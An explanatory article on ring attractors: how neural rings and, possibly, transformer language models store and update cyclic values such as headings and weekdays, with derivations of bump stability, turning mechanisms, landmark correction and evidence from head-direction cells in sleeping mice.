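# Ring attractors and cyclic state: how brains and language models store, update and resist changes to a value on a circle

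## Cyclic values, attractors and transformers: the background

An animal that turns in the dark must remember the direction it was facing and update that memory by the size of the turn. A language model asked for the day three days after Friday must likewise move the right distance around a cycle, from Friday to Monday. Neuroscientists explain the animal's ability with the ring attractor, a network of neurons whose joint activity behaves like a point on a ring. Connections between the neurons keep the point on the ring, and movement signals shift it around the ring. Researchers have also found circular representations of weekdays and months inside language models, which raises the question of whether these circles work like ring attractors.

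An animal tracks its heading using at least two kinds of neuron. Head-direction cells fire most when the head points in one particular direction. Angular-head-velocity cells signal how fast and which way the head is turning. Adding up these turning signals can update the heading from moment to moment, a process called velocity integration. *Integration of vestibular and visual cues for navigation, visual processing and perception*, a 2023 review, lists evidence for both kinds of cell in rodents, insects, fish, birds, bats and primates, and traces both signals mainly to the balance organs of the inner ear. Head-direction cells keep their properties in darkness, according to *On the time course of short-term forgetting* (2015), whereas permanent loss of the ear's semicircular canals disrupts the heading signal for good. However, *Maintaining a Cognitive Map in Darkness* (2012) summarizes rat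 studies in which the heading signal had drifted significantly after two minutes without vision, with no bias toward either side.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested language models on 49 prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is", one for every pair of a weekday and a step of one to seven days. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, two small models with public weights, got 29 and 31 right. The older GPT-2 got 8 right, one more than expected from guessing. On the same 49 combinations, *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 86% for a Llama model, 77% for a Qwen model and 59% for a Mistral model. These scores don't show how the models reached their answers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) traces the weekday answers of Llama-3.1-8B to neurons that also do ordinary addition,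 but it remains unclear how the model numbers the days.

### Cyclic and ordinal values

A cyclic state is a value that returns to its start after a full cycle, such as a heading, a weekday or a count modulo k (the remainder after division by k). An ordinal state, such as a letter's place in the alphabet or a running count, has an order and two ends. Numbering the values in order gives the right distances for an ordinal state, where A and Z are the two letters farthest apart, but not for a cyclic one. If Monday is 0 and Sunday is 6, their numbers are farther apart than those of any other two days, although Monday directly follows Sunday.

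An angle written as a single number has the same seam, as Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018) show for rotations in a plane in *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*. The angle tends to 0 as a rotation approaches zero from one side and to 2π as it approaches from the other, so two almost identical rotations can get numbers almost 2π apart. Zhou, Yang and colleagues argue that such jumps are harder for neural networks to fit. Representing the rotation by the pair (cos θ, sin θ) avoids the jump.

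For the weekdays, Engels and colleagues assign day α the point

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)).

This gives seven points on a circle of radius 1, about 51.4° apart. Each day is now 0.87 from both of its neighbours, including Sunday from Monday. Adding three days means turning by three sevenths of a circle, about 154°. With Monday at 0°, Friday is at about 206°, and adding three days takes it to 360°, which is Monday again, so the addition needs no special rule for the end of the week.

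*SoK* (2021), a survey of how vision networks encode vehicle orientation, points out that neither the cosine nor the sine alone determines the angle. On the weekday circle, Tuesday and Sunday have the same cosine, 0.62. The seven sines happen to differ, but they put the days in the wrong order, with Thursday (0.43) between Monday (0) and Tuesday (0.78).

The description so far covers only where the points lie. To explain what happens to a state that moves away from its point, we need some vocabulary from dynamical systems theory.

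### Fixed points, attractors and basins

Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define a dynamical system as a set of variables together with the rules that determine how they change over time. The state is the value of all the variables at one moment. Consider a system with a single variable x and the update

x(t+1) = 5 + 0.8 · (x(t) − 5).

The update leaves x = 5 unchanged, so 5 is a fixed point. If the system starts at 6 instead, the error of 1 shrinks to 0.8, then 0.64, and is about 0.01 after 20 steps. If the factor were 1 instead of 0.8, the error would stay at 1, and if it were 1.2, the error would grow 38-fold over the same 20 steps.

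An attractor is a state, or set of states, to which a system returns after a small push. The value 5 is an attractor only when the factor is 0.8. When the factor is 1, every value is a fixed point but none is an attractor. Such a system can store any number, but it also keeps any error, because a push in a neutral direction neither grows nor shrinks.

When the state has several variables, a matrix called the Jacobian replaces the single factor. It describes how a small change in each variable of the old state affects each variable of the new state. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which it multiplies errors along certain directions, and where they are complex, the matrix also rotates the error. If the system applies the same update repeatedly, errors near a fixed point die away when every eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1, and some errors grow when any eigenvalue has an absolute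 value above 1. If the largest absolute value is exactly 1, the Jacobian alone is not enough to determine whether errors die away or grow.

Suppose the state is a point in a plane, and each update multiplies its distance from a circle by 0.8 but leaves its angle unchanged. On the circle, the Jacobian has eigenvalue 0.8 in the direction perpendicular to the circle and 1 in the direction along it, so after a small push the state gradually returns to the circle but keeps any change in angle. A continuous attractor is an unbroken set of steady states with these properties, and a ring attractor is a continuous attractor that forms a closed loop.

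A weak extra pull towards the nearest of the seven weekday points would break the ring into seven separate attractors. Each would have its own basin, the region of starting states from which the system ends up at that attractor. On the circle, each basin would be an arc extending about 26° to either side of its day, so the state would return to its day after a push of 20° but move to the next day after a push of 30°. Khona and Fiete describe similar behaviour in a premotor area of the mouse brain, in a task with a delay of about a second between a cue and a choice of two responses. Disturbances during the delay either faded or switched the activity to the opposite state, and when it switched, the mouse made the wrong choice.

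Systems with the same seven points on a circle can therefore respond quite differently to a push. To tell them apart, one has to push the state and watch where it goes, because a plot of the points would look the same.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In the standard account, published by Elhage and colleagues in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2021, these vectors pass through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer and an MLP, a small feedforward network that processes each token position separately. Both layers read from the residual stream, which is the vector at each position, and add their output to it. After the last block, a final step converts the vector into a score for each possible next token.

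Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so a change to the stream carries through to later layers by default. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) writes the Jacobian of a layer as J = I + R, where I is the identity matrix and R is what the block contributes. If R were zero, every eigenvalue would be 1 and every change would persist in full. To shrink an error to 0.8 of its size, a block must have learned to contribute −0.2 times that error.

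Attention is the only operation that makes tokens depend on one another, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It compares the current position's query with the keys up to that point, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. The model caches past keys and values to avoid recomputing them. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) divides a run into two phases: the model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, then generates the answer token by token, adding a new key and value to the cache each time. Each generated token becomes input for the next step.

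Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses the word only in this sense, which excludes prompting. Typically an experimenter adds a vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer, once or at successive positions, and the remaining layers process the result, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes.

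### Where a state could persist

In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) distinguish three ordered dimensions of a transformer: its layers, its input positions and its steps of generation. A state could persist along any of them. An experimenter could steer the vector at the word "Friday", halfway up the network, so that it represents Saturday.

The change may persist through the later layers at the same position. Those layers can pass it on, amplify it or counteract it, but the process ends after a limited number of layers.

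The change may also persist across token positions. The layers above the intervention compute their keys and values from the altered vector, and these stay in the cache, where later tokens can attend to them after the intervention ends. The effect depends on the layer at which the change is made. In the weekday task, Engels and colleagues found that the model copies the day to the final token at layers 15 to 17, and that changing the day at its original position has much less effect from then on.

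Finally, the change may persist through the generated text. If the model writes "Saturday", that word is part of the input for everything that follows, even if no trace of the original push remains in the cache. However, the model may not use what it wrote. Mozer and colleagues describe a guessing game in which Gemini 3 Thinking settled on the number 42 in its written reasoning, then answered "lower" when the player guessed 42.

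Of the three, the layers are where the word "attractor" causes most trouble. A recurrent network applies one and the same update over and over, so it makes sense to ask where its state ends up. An ordinary transformer applies each layer once, and each layer is a different function. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, write this as

H^(l+1) = F^(l)(H^(l)),

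where H^(l) collects the vectors at all positions on entry to layer l, and the function F carries the layer's number because it changes from one layer to the next. A fixed point of one layer need not be a fixed point of the next. Nor do the eigenvalues of single layers settle the matter. Let one layer send an error (x, y) to (2y, 0) and another send it to (0, 2x). Either of them, applied twice, wipes out any error, and all their eigenvalues are zero. Yet the second followed by the first turns (x, y) into (4x, 0).

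Nishikawa and colleagues therefore use "basin" in a weaker sense, for a set of states that lead to the same output, or nearly the same output probabilities, after the remaining layers process them. Researchers can measure this, but two states may yield the same word while staying far apart inside the model. They can also measure contraction, the shrinking of the distance between two states as the network processes them. Contraction alone does not establish a weekday attractor, because a layer that halves every distance also brings Friday closer to Saturday. For a finite stack of layers, a sensible requirement is that differences among states representing Friday shrink while the difference between Friday and Saturday remains.

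Even that would not meet the standard neuroscientists apply to brain circuits. Khona and Fiete point out that a purely feedforward projection can also confine activity to a few dimensions and quickly erase disturbances. They consider an attractor's decisive sign to be that the same set of states persists across very different conditions, including after the input that specified the value has gone. In an ordinary transformer, the word "Friday" stays in the prompt and its keys and values stay in the cache, so if a steered state drifts back to Friday, later layers may have read the day again.

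## How a ring of neurons holds an angle and turns it

A ring attractor can hold an angle without any input that specifies it. In the standard model, every neuron receives the same constant input, so only the connections between neurons can maintain the stored direction. Each neuron has a preferred direction θ, the heading at which it fires most. The neurons form a ring when ordered by θ, because 360° is the same direction as 0°. This ring describes how the neurons are connected, and neighbours on it need not be close together in the brain, as Stringer, Trappenberg and colleagues (2002) point out in *Self-organizing continuous attractor networks and path integration*.

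### The ring equation

Let u(θ) be the total input to the neuron with preferred direction θ. The neuron's firing rate is [u]₊, which equals u when u is positive and 0 otherwise. The input changes over time according to

τ du/dt = −u + I + w * [u]₊.

The term −u is a leak. By itself it would reduce the input to 37% of its value in one time constant τ, for which the examples below use 10 milliseconds. The constant I is the drive that all neurons share. The last term is the input from the rest of the ring. To calculate it, multiply each neuron's firing rate by the strength of its connection to the neuron at θ, and average the results around the ring:

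(w * [u]₊)(θ) = (1/2π) ∫ w(θ − φ) [u(φ)]₊ dφ.

The strength w depends only on the angle between the two neurons' preferred directions. A simple choice is

w(θ) = J₀ + J₁ cos θ.

With J₀ = −2 and J₁ = 4, the connection strength is 2 between neurons with the same preferred direction, 0 between neurons 60° apart and −6 between neurons on opposite sides of the ring. Each neuron therefore excites neurons less than 60° away and inhibits those farther away.

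Shun-ichi Amari worked out the theory of networks with this pattern of excitation and inhibition in 1977. *CANNs* (He, Tuerhong and colleagues, 2026), a software toolkit for simulating continuous attractors, traces the field to that work. *Theory of orientation tuning in visual cortex* (Ben-Yishai, Lev Bar-Or and Sompolinsky, 1995) analysed a ring with cosine-shaped connections as a model of vision. The angle in that model was the tilt of a line, which repeats every 180° rather than 360°. In the same year, *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction* (Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues, 1995) used strong excitation between neighbours and strong inhibition between distant cells to explain head-direction cells.

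### Why a bump forms

Suppose at first that all neurons fire at the same rate. The cosine part of the weights averages to zero around the ring, so the input settles where u = I + J₀u. For the weights above and I = 1, that is u = 1/3. Now add a small ripple, ε cos θ, which makes the neurons near 0° slightly more active and those near 180° slightly less. The connections return this ripple to the neurons multiplied by J₁/2, where the factor of one half comes from averaging cos²θ around the ring. The leak removes the ripple at a rate of 1 per τ. Its net rate of growth is therefore

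−1 + J₁/2 per τ,

which is positive when J₁ exceeds 2. Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Equilibrium States and Their Stability in the Head-Direction Ring Network*, derive the same expression for neurons with a smooth, S-shaped response, except that the slope of the response multiplies J₁.

At J₁ = 4 the ripple grows 2.7-fold every 10 milliseconds. Any small fluctuation can start it, and its shape determines where on the ring the bump appears. Growth stops because firing rates cannot be negative. Once the ripple is large enough, the neurons on the far side fall silent and stop contributing to the feedback. When half the ring is silent, the feedback factor for a cosine-shaped pattern has dropped from J₁/2 to J₁/4, which is exactly 1 at J₁ = 4. The feedback then replaces what the leak removes, and the bump holds steady.

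J₁ alone sets the width of the bump. Solving the equation gives a width of about 211° at J₁ = 3, 180° at J₁ = 4 and 120° at J₁ ≈ 10.2. The drive I affects only the height, and doubling I doubles every firing rate. J₀ has to be negative enough to limit the total activity. At J₁ = 4 and J₀ = 0, for instance, there would be no steady bump because activity would keep growing.

The equation is the same for every position of the bump, because the drive is uniform and the weights depend only on the difference between two angles. Wang and Zhang prove that if u(θ) is a steady state, then so is u(θ − θ₀) for any rotation θ₀, because rotating the pattern shifts both sides of the equation by the same amount. The steady states therefore form an unbroken loop, with one state for each heading. Khona and Fiete list three ingredients that are generally sufficient for a continuous attractor like this: something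 that bounds the activity, recurrent connections strong enough to create a pattern, and a continuous symmetry in the weights.

Stringer and colleagues simulated one way a brain could learn such weights. While a simulated animal turned through all headings in the light, visual input made each of 100 cells fire around its preferred direction. The connection between two cells grew stronger whenever both were active. Cells with similar preferred directions are often active together, so two full rotations produced nearly bell-shaped weights, strongest between neighbours. The researchers then showed the network a heading of 180° for 25 time constants and switched the visual input off. A stable bump remained at 600 time constants.

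A ring can hold patterns other than a single bump. Wang and Zhang added a cos 2θ term to the weights, which strengthens the connections between opposite neurons. With suitable connection strengths, the same network could hold either one bump or two bumps 180° apart, and both patterns survived small disturbances in simulation. If two bumps turned at half the animal's speed, each neuron would still fire at only one heading. Recording from one head-direction cell at a time would therefore not reveal how many bumps there are.

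### A worked example

Take J₁ = 4, J₀ = −2 and I = 1, and try a bump centred on 0°, u(θ) = B cos θ. It is positive from −90° to 90°, so half the ring is active. Averaged around the whole ring, the firing rate is B/π. If each neuron's rate is first multiplied by cos θ, the average is B/4. Putting both averages into the right-hand side gives

I + J₀(B/π) + J₁(B/4) cos θ = 1 − 2B/π + B cos θ.

For a steady state this must equal B cos θ, so 1 − 2B/π = 0 and B = π/2. The neuron at the centre of the bump fires at about 1.57, neurons 60° away fire at half that rate, and neurons more than 90° away are silent.

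We can test whether the bump is stable by adding a small disturbance to u and following it with the Jacobian. Because time is continuous here, the eigenvalues are growth rates. A negative eigenvalue means the disturbance shrinks, and a neutral direction has eigenvalue 0 instead of the 1 it would have in discrete time.

The connections can produce only patterns of the form a + b cos θ + c sin θ, so any other part of a disturbance fades at the leak's rate of 1 per τ. For a small disturbance of this form, the ring equation becomes

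τ da/dt = −2a − (2/π)b

τ db/dt = (4/π)a

τ dc/dt = 0.

The first two equations describe changes in the bump's height and width. Their eigenvalues satisfy λ² + 2λ + 8/π² = 0, which gives

λ = −1 ± √(1 − 8/π²), or about −0.57 and −1.43 per τ.

Both are negative, so the bump recovers its shape. After 50 milliseconds, even the slower of the two changes has shrunk to about 6% of its original size.

The third equation, which has eigenvalue 0, describes a rotation of the bump. When c is small, B cos θ + c sin θ is almost exactly B cos(θ − c/B), so adding c sin θ rotates the bump by c/B radians. A push of c = 0.1 turns it by about 3.6°, and the network does not turn it back.

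This zero does not depend on the particular numbers. Rotating a steady bump slightly gives another steady bump, so the difference between the two can neither grow nor shrink. *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* (2026) shows that rotating the bump is the change that requires the least effort from the network, and rotation is also the change needed to update a heading.

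The neutral direction lets the ring add up signals. Suppose a weak, constant input pushes u by 0.01 per τ. If it pushes along the direction with eigenvalue −0.57, the displacement levels off at about 0.018, where the decay balances the push. If it pushes along sin θ, and turns with the bump, the displacement keeps growing and the bump turns by about 0.36° per τ, or 36° in a second. When the input stops, the bump stays at its new position.

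If an input reaches only silent neurons and is too weak to make them fire, no other neuron receives a changed signal and the input's effect fades completely. To move the bump, an input has to change the firing more on one side of the bump than on the other.

*Interpretable Nonlinear Dynamic Modeling of Neural Trajectories* (2016) reduces the whole ring to two variables, the overall activity r and the angle θ:

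τ_r dr/dt = r₀ − r

τ_θ dθ/dt = I(t).

The activity returns to r₀ after a push, while the angle adds up the input I(t), here a turning signal rather than a constant drive. The two equations don't specify how a turning-speed signal could change only the angle.

### Turning the bump by changing the weights

Kechen Zhang gave an exact answer in 1996. Mei, Lavian and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-ring shifter network computes head direction in zebrafish*, set out the derivation, which takes only a few lines. A steady bump u satisfies

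u = I + w * [u]₊.

Let a prime stand for the slope with respect to θ. The drive I is constant, so taking the slope of both sides gives

u′ = w′ * [u]₊.

Now add γw′ to the weights, where γ is a small number. The original terms of the ring equation still cancel, and only the contribution of the added weights is left:

τ du/dt = γ w′ * [u]₊ = γu′.

This equation describes a pattern that moves without changing shape. Its solution is the original bump evaluated at θ + γt/τ, which moves at speed |γ|/τ, towards smaller angles when γ is positive and larger angles when it is negative. Zhang's rule sets γ = −τω, where ω is the head's turning speed, so the bump moves exactly as fast as the head.

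For τ = 10 milliseconds and γ = 0.063, the speed is 6.3 radians per second, or about 360° per second. The change in the weights is small. In the worked example, w′(θ) is −4 sin θ, and the new weights are

−2 + 4 cos θ − 0.252 sin θ ≈ −2 + 4.01 cos(θ + 3.6°).

Each neuron now sends its strongest excitation to a point 3.6° to one side of its own preferred direction, so the bump moves 3.6° in each time constant.

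In Zhang's scheme the bump has the same height and width at every speed, so the neurons' firing depends on heading alone. However, the connections would have to change strength whenever the head turned faster or slower. Hahnloser, Xie and Seung (2001), in *A theory of neural integration in the head-direction system*, consider models with fixed connections more plausible. Mei and colleagues do not rule out Zhang's scheme in principle, because some neurons connect to the output ends of other neurons and can adjust the signals passing through them.

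### Turning the bump with fixed weights

Skaggs and colleagues had already proposed a circuit in which the activity changes while the connections stay fixed. It adds two rings of "rotation cells", one for right turns and one for left turns. Each rotation cell receives input from the head-direction cell at the same place on the ring and from the vestibular system, the balance organs and the nerve cells they supply. It fires only when both inputs are active, so each rotation ring carries a copy of the bump only during turns in its own direction.

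Each right rotation cell excites the head-direction cells just to its right, and each left rotation cell excites those just to its left. When the animal turns right, the copy of the bump in the right rotation cells excites the right flank of the original, and the bump moves right. This activates a new set of rotation cells, which move the bump again, and the process repeats until the vestibular signal stops. Faster turns produce a stronger signal, which moves the bump faster.

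A little trigonometry shows that two such rings can reproduce Zhang's changing weights. Suppose both rings carry copies of the bump, one with connections offset by an angle φ to one side and the other with connections offset by φ to the other side. A turn multiplies the activity of the first ring by 1 + g and that of the second by 1 − g. The cosine parts of their combined connections are then proportional to

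½(1 + g) cos(θ − φ) + ½(1 − g) cos(θ + φ) = cos φ (cos θ + g tan φ sin θ).

When the animal is still, g is 0, the two offsets cancel and the bump stays where it is. During a turn, the sine term has the same form as Zhang's γw′, with γ = −g tan φ. The bump then moves at speed g tan φ/τ without any change in the connections. With an offset of 30° and τ = 10 milliseconds, a speed of 360° per second requires g ≈ 0.11, so one ring is 11% more active than at rest and the other 11% less. This calculation assumes the two rings copy the bump instantly. In most published models, the turning signal adds to the neurons' input rather than multiplying their activity.

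Xie and colleagues showed in 2002 that the two offset rings can also sustain the bump themselves, without a central ring. Hahnloser, Xie and Seung had analysed a similar two-ring network a year earlier, with particular attention to slow synapses. The bump in such a network reaches its top speed when one of the two rings falls silent. In the formula above this happens at g = 1, and the top speed is tan φ/τ. If τ were 100 milliseconds, the top speed would be 331° per second for an offset of 30° and 992° per second for an offset of 60°. Hahnloser and colleagues likewise found that the top speed depends only on the time constant and the offset within each ring, and that it increases as the offset approaches 90°.

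Below its top speed, the bump should move at a speed proportional to the turning signal, or the stored angle will be wrong after a fast turn even if it is right after a slow one. Hahnloser and colleagues got this proportionality over a wide range of speeds only when the connections within and between the two rings varied equally strongly with angle. Small differences made the bump move too slowly or too fast at high speeds. The fixed connections in the offset-ring circuit therefore need careful adjustment, although the circuit doesn't need connections that change rapidly.

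Mei and colleagues show that only the difference in activity between the two rings has to be proportional to the speed of the turn. Both rings may become more active during a turn, as long as one gains more than the other, whereas in early models the activity of one ring rose by as much as the other's fell. Mei and colleagues also prove that the bumps on all three rings can stay perfectly aligned as they move. If the rings shared the same tissue, their bumps would look like one, and an experimenter could tell the cells apart only by how they respond to left and right turns.

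A network can also develop this arrangement through training. In *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system* (2019), a recurrent network learned to track heading from angular velocity. Some of its units came to act as a compass, while others became "shifters", each active mainly during turns in one direction. Cutting the outgoing connections of the clockwise shifters significantly impaired clockwise rotation of the bump and sped up counterclockwise rotation. Cutting those of the counterclockwise shifters impaired counterclockwise rotation. These results fit a circuit in which the two groups push the bump in opposite directions and the difference between them determines how it moves.

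The same idea extends to positions in two dimensions. *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008) models grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. Each neuron in the model has a preferred direction. Its outgoing connections are shifted a few neurons in that direction, and it receives extra input when the animal moves that way. This shifts the activity pattern across the sheet of neurons as the animal walks.

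### How landmarks correct the angle

Errors accumulate as the network adds up turns. Skaggs and colleagues regard this as unavoidable in any plausible model of the heading system, so they included a second input, from cells that detect visual landmarks. Each of these cells responds when a particular feature appears at a particular angle relative to the head. It starts with weak connections to all head-direction cells, and learning adjusts their strength.

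The learning rule changes a connection only while the landmark cell is active. The connection grows stronger if the head-direction cell at its other end is firing strongly, and weaker if that cell is nearly silent. Suppose a distant card always lies at a bearing of 30°, and a landmark cell responds when the card is straight ahead. The landmark cell is then active only while the bump is at 30°, so it develops strong connections to the head-direction cells there and loses its connections to the others. If the card's bearing varied, the connections would end up weaker and more spread out. Landmarks with a stable bearing therefore gain the most influence. This agrees with recordings in which a card had less influence on the head-direction cells of rats that had been disoriented during training.

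In the ring equation, a landmark at bearing θ_L makes the drive slightly uneven, from I to I + ε cos(θ − θ_L). Let ψ be the current position of the bump. In the worked example, a weak landmark input turns the bump at the rate

dψ/dt = (ε/Bτ) sin(θ_L − ψ).

The bump moves towards the landmark's bearing from either side. With ε = 0.05, which is 5% of the constant drive, small errors shrink to 37% of their size in about 0.31 seconds. An error of 20° would fall to about 7° in that time. The correction is fastest at an error of 90° and is zero at exactly 180°, where a small deviation to either side determines which way the bump turns.

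The landmark's pull can limit errors without suddenly resetting the angle. Suppose the turning signal is wrong by a constant 10° per second. In the dark, the stored angle would be off by 600° after a minute, more than one and a half turns. With the landmark in view, the stored angle would settle about 3° off, where the landmark's pull balances the error in the turning signal.

While the landmark is visible, the eigenvalue for rotation is about −0.03 per τ instead of 0, so the angle is no longer neutral and the ring has a single attractor at the landmark's bearing. To test whether the ring itself holds the angle, an experimenter therefore has to remove the landmark and any other heading-dependent input before pushing the bump.

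### Systems that resemble a ring attractor

Several other systems have states on a circle or can store a continuous value. The table lists what each would do if an experimenter pushed it by 10°, or by a comparable amount for the line, and then waited.

| System | Left alone | After a push along the circle or line |
|---|---|---|
| Ring attractor | Stays where it is | Keeps the change |
| Circle of input-driven states | Follows its input | Returns to the value set by the input |
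| Discrete attractors on a circle | Stays at one of a few points | Returns to the nearest point |
| Limit cycle | Keeps circulating | Keeps circulating, ahead of or behind its old schedule |
| Line attractor | Stays where it is | Keeps the change, unless it reaches an end |

A network's activity can trace a circle even if the network has no memory. Suppose J₁ is 1 in the ring equation and the network receives an input that peaks at the current heading. The network responds with a hill of activity at that heading, and the activity traces a closed loop as the heading changes. The connections make the hill twice as high as the input alone would. But because J₁ is below 2, the network cannot sustain the hill without the input. Once the input is gone, the hill shrinks at a rate of 0.5 per τ, and less than 1% remains after 100 milliseconds. In a ring attractor, the bump instead stays at its last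 position.

Discrete attractors can also lie on a circle, like the seven weekday points in the previous section, but after the input has gone they can keep only one of a limited set of values. Khona and Fiete explain the difference between discrete and continuous attractors by the symmetry of the weights. If the connection between any two neurons is equally strong in both directions, a simple network generally has separate fixed points. A continuum of fixed points requires the stronger condition that the weights stay the same when all neurons shift around the ring. Skaggs and colleagues warned that large departures from this symmetry could give a head-direction ring strong attractors at a few points.

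Discrete attractors also respond differently to slow turns. Suppose the pull towards the seven points adds −κ sin 7ψ to the motion of the angle:

dψ/dt = ω − κ sin 7ψ.

If κ is 20° per second, a turn slower than that never carries the state out of its basin. The pull cancels the turning signal, and the state stops slightly to one side of its stable point. A ring attractor without this pull would follow the slow turn all the way round. This sticking would be a fault when tracking a heading, but it might help when storing a weekday, since there is no day between Friday and Saturday.

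A limit cycle is a loop around which the state keeps moving without any input. Two short equations from *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) make the comparison easy. They describe a simple ring attractor by its distance r from the centre and its angle θ:

dr/dt = r(1 − r), dθ/dt = 0.

The first equation returns the state to the circle r = 1, and the second keeps the angle constant. Replacing the 0 in the second equation with a constant speed turns the ring attractor into a limit cycle. The limit cycle has the same loop and pulls nearby states back to it in the same way. A push along the loop has a lasting effect in both systems, since an oscillator pushed ahead stays ahead of where it would have been. Without a push, the state stays still on the ring attractor but keeps moving around the limit cycle.

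Depending on its weights, the neural ring can keep its bump circulating or let it settle. If the extra weights γw′ stayed in place permanently, the bump would circulate even while the animal sat still, once a second for γ = 0.063. With perfectly symmetric weights and bounded, steadily increasing response functions, the bump cannot circulate permanently. For such networks, Wang and Zhang construct an energy that always falls until the activity reaches a steady state, and activity that kept returning to an earlier state would have to regain energy.

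A pair of oscillators can nevertheless store an angle if the network compares them. In *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023), the network stores the heading as the phase difference between two oscillators running at the same speed. Their combined output produces a steady bump on a ring of other neurons. Over a short period this bump looks the same as a ring attractor's, although the activity maintaining it never settles. Turning signals move the bump by delaying one oscillator relative to the other.

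A line attractor is the ordinal counterpart of the ring. Sebastian Seung proposed one in 1996 to explain how the brain keeps the eyes still after they have moved to a new position. An eye can point further left or further right, but unlike a heading, its position never comes back to its start by continuing in one direction. In the simplest version, a single number x stands for the position, and the network returns a fraction k of its own activity as feedback:

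τ dx/dt = −x + kx + b(t).

If k is exactly 1, the feedback cancels the leak and x adds up the movement signal b(t), keeping its value when the signal stops. If k is 0.99, x decays with a time constant of 100τ, which is one second for τ = 10 milliseconds. If k is 1.01, x grows exponentially with the same time constant, and if k is 10% too high, x grows 2.7-fold every 100 milliseconds. Khona and Fiete contrast this line attractor's need for fine tuning with networks that form a bump. In the worked example, raising J₁ by 10% narrows the bump from 180° to about 172° and makes it taller, but the bump can still rest at any angle because the weights are still symmetric.

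The line in the equation has no ends, but a real line attractor has two, because neurons cannot fire at negative or unlimited rates. At an end, further input in the same direction has no effect. For example, if a line attractor stored letters and stopped at Z, adding five to X would give Z, and subtracting five again would give U instead of X. A ring has no ends, so it doesn't lose input this way. On a ring of weekdays, adding five days to Friday gives Wednesday, and subtracting five returns to Friday. But a ring cannot store the number of completed turns, since a turn of 370° leaves the bump in the same place as a turn of 10°.

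## Evidence for ring attractors in animals

Ranck discovered head-direction cells in rat cortex in the 1980s, and Taube and Ranck described them in two papers in 1990, as *Neural encoding of large-scale three-dimensional space* recounts. They recorded the cells in the postsubiculum, a region beside the hippocampus. According to *Allocentric directional processing in the rodent and human retrosplenial cortex*, the cells' firing depended on the direction of the head, not the body, and researchers think the cells together cover all headings.

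These findings fit both a ring attractor and a simpler explanation, in which each cell responds separately to visual and balance signals that depend on the animal's heading. To distinguish between the two, researchers had to record many cells at once, remove those signals and disturb the cells' activity.

### What the model predicts

Khona and Fiete list five predictions of attractor models. For a heading, they are:

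1. The activity of the whole population stays close to a one-dimensional ring of states.
2. After a push away from the ring, the activity quickly returns to it.
3. The ring stays the same over time, in different surroundings, in sleep, and after the loss of any input that specifies the heading.
4. Equal turns of the head move the activity equal distances along the ring. This applies only to networks that add up turns.
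5. The connections have a suitable structure, such as a symmetry around the ring.

The memoryless network in the previous section, which receives the heading as input, can meet several of these predictions. Equal turns produce equal steps along its loop, and its activity returns after a push because the input has not changed. It fails the third prediction because the loop disappears when the input is removed.

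Khona and Fiete therefore treat the third prediction as decisive. They count suitable wiring as strong support for the theory but not proof, and the theory does not require any particular anatomy.

### The ring in sleeping mice

Sleep removes most of the inputs that could specify a heading, since the animal's head is still and its eyes are closed. In 2015, researchers recorded from seven mice as they foraged in an open space and slept for about five hours before or afterwards. They recorded an average of eight cells per session in the anterodorsal nucleus of the thalamus, a deep structure that passes signals to the cortex, and five in the postsubiculum.

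In the waking mice, two head-direction cells tended to fire together if their preferred directions were less than 60° apart, and at different times if they were farther apart. This relationship held in both main stages of sleep. A decoder trained on waking activity could therefore estimate an internal heading while the mouse slept. In rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep this heading moved about as fast as in waking, and in slow-wave sleep about ten times faster.

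Other cells fail this test. *Transformation of the head-direction signal into a spatial code* compared postsubicular cells that signal almost pure heading with cells whose firing also depends on the animal's location. Pairs of heading cells kept their correlations in sleep, while pairs of location-dependent cells lost much of theirs. Khona and Fiete similarly report that grid cells keep their relationships to one another overnight, while place cells, which fire at particular locations, do not.

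Researchers have also recovered the ring without using the measured heading. The spike counts of all the recorded thalamic cells in a window of about 100 milliseconds define one point in a space with one axis per cell, and a half-hour session gives a cloud of points. To find the cloud's shape, the researchers drew a ball around every point and increased the radius. As the balls grow, they merge and enclose holes, most of which soon fill in. In one 31-minute session, a single ring-shaped hole stayed open while the radius grew from about 16 to 43, in units of the square root of the firing rate.

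They then fitted a closed curve to the cloud and marked it off in equal lengths. Apart from an arbitrary starting point and direction, position along the curve closely matched the measured head angle, as the fourth prediction requires. It also explained the cells' activity better than the measured angle did. Accounting for the measured angle left 25% of the shared variation between neurons, while accounting for position on the curve left 6%. The cells therefore follow a common internal angle that sometimes differs from the real one. A shared input with errors would have the same effect, so this result alone does not establish a ring attractor.

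The REM data are harder to explain by sensory input. The REM ring was almost identical to the waking ring, and no angle along it was clearly favoured. When activity moved off the ring, it tended to return, whereas movements along the ring cancelled out on average. The internal angle wandered at random, and in one mouse it typically changed by about 60° in a second.

*Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* applied a different method to the same published recordings and also found a ring with a single hole in waking and REM sleep. This supports the analysis but adds no data from new animals. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* extends the result to inhibitory cells in the postsubiculum, which stayed coupled to the head-direction cells during REM sleep.

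During non-REM sleep, the activity spread over a cone instead of a single ring, with the waking ring as the cone's rim. The angle around the cone still represented a heading, but the overall firing rate rose and fell, at times almost to zero. Varying the drive I in the ring equation would have this effect.

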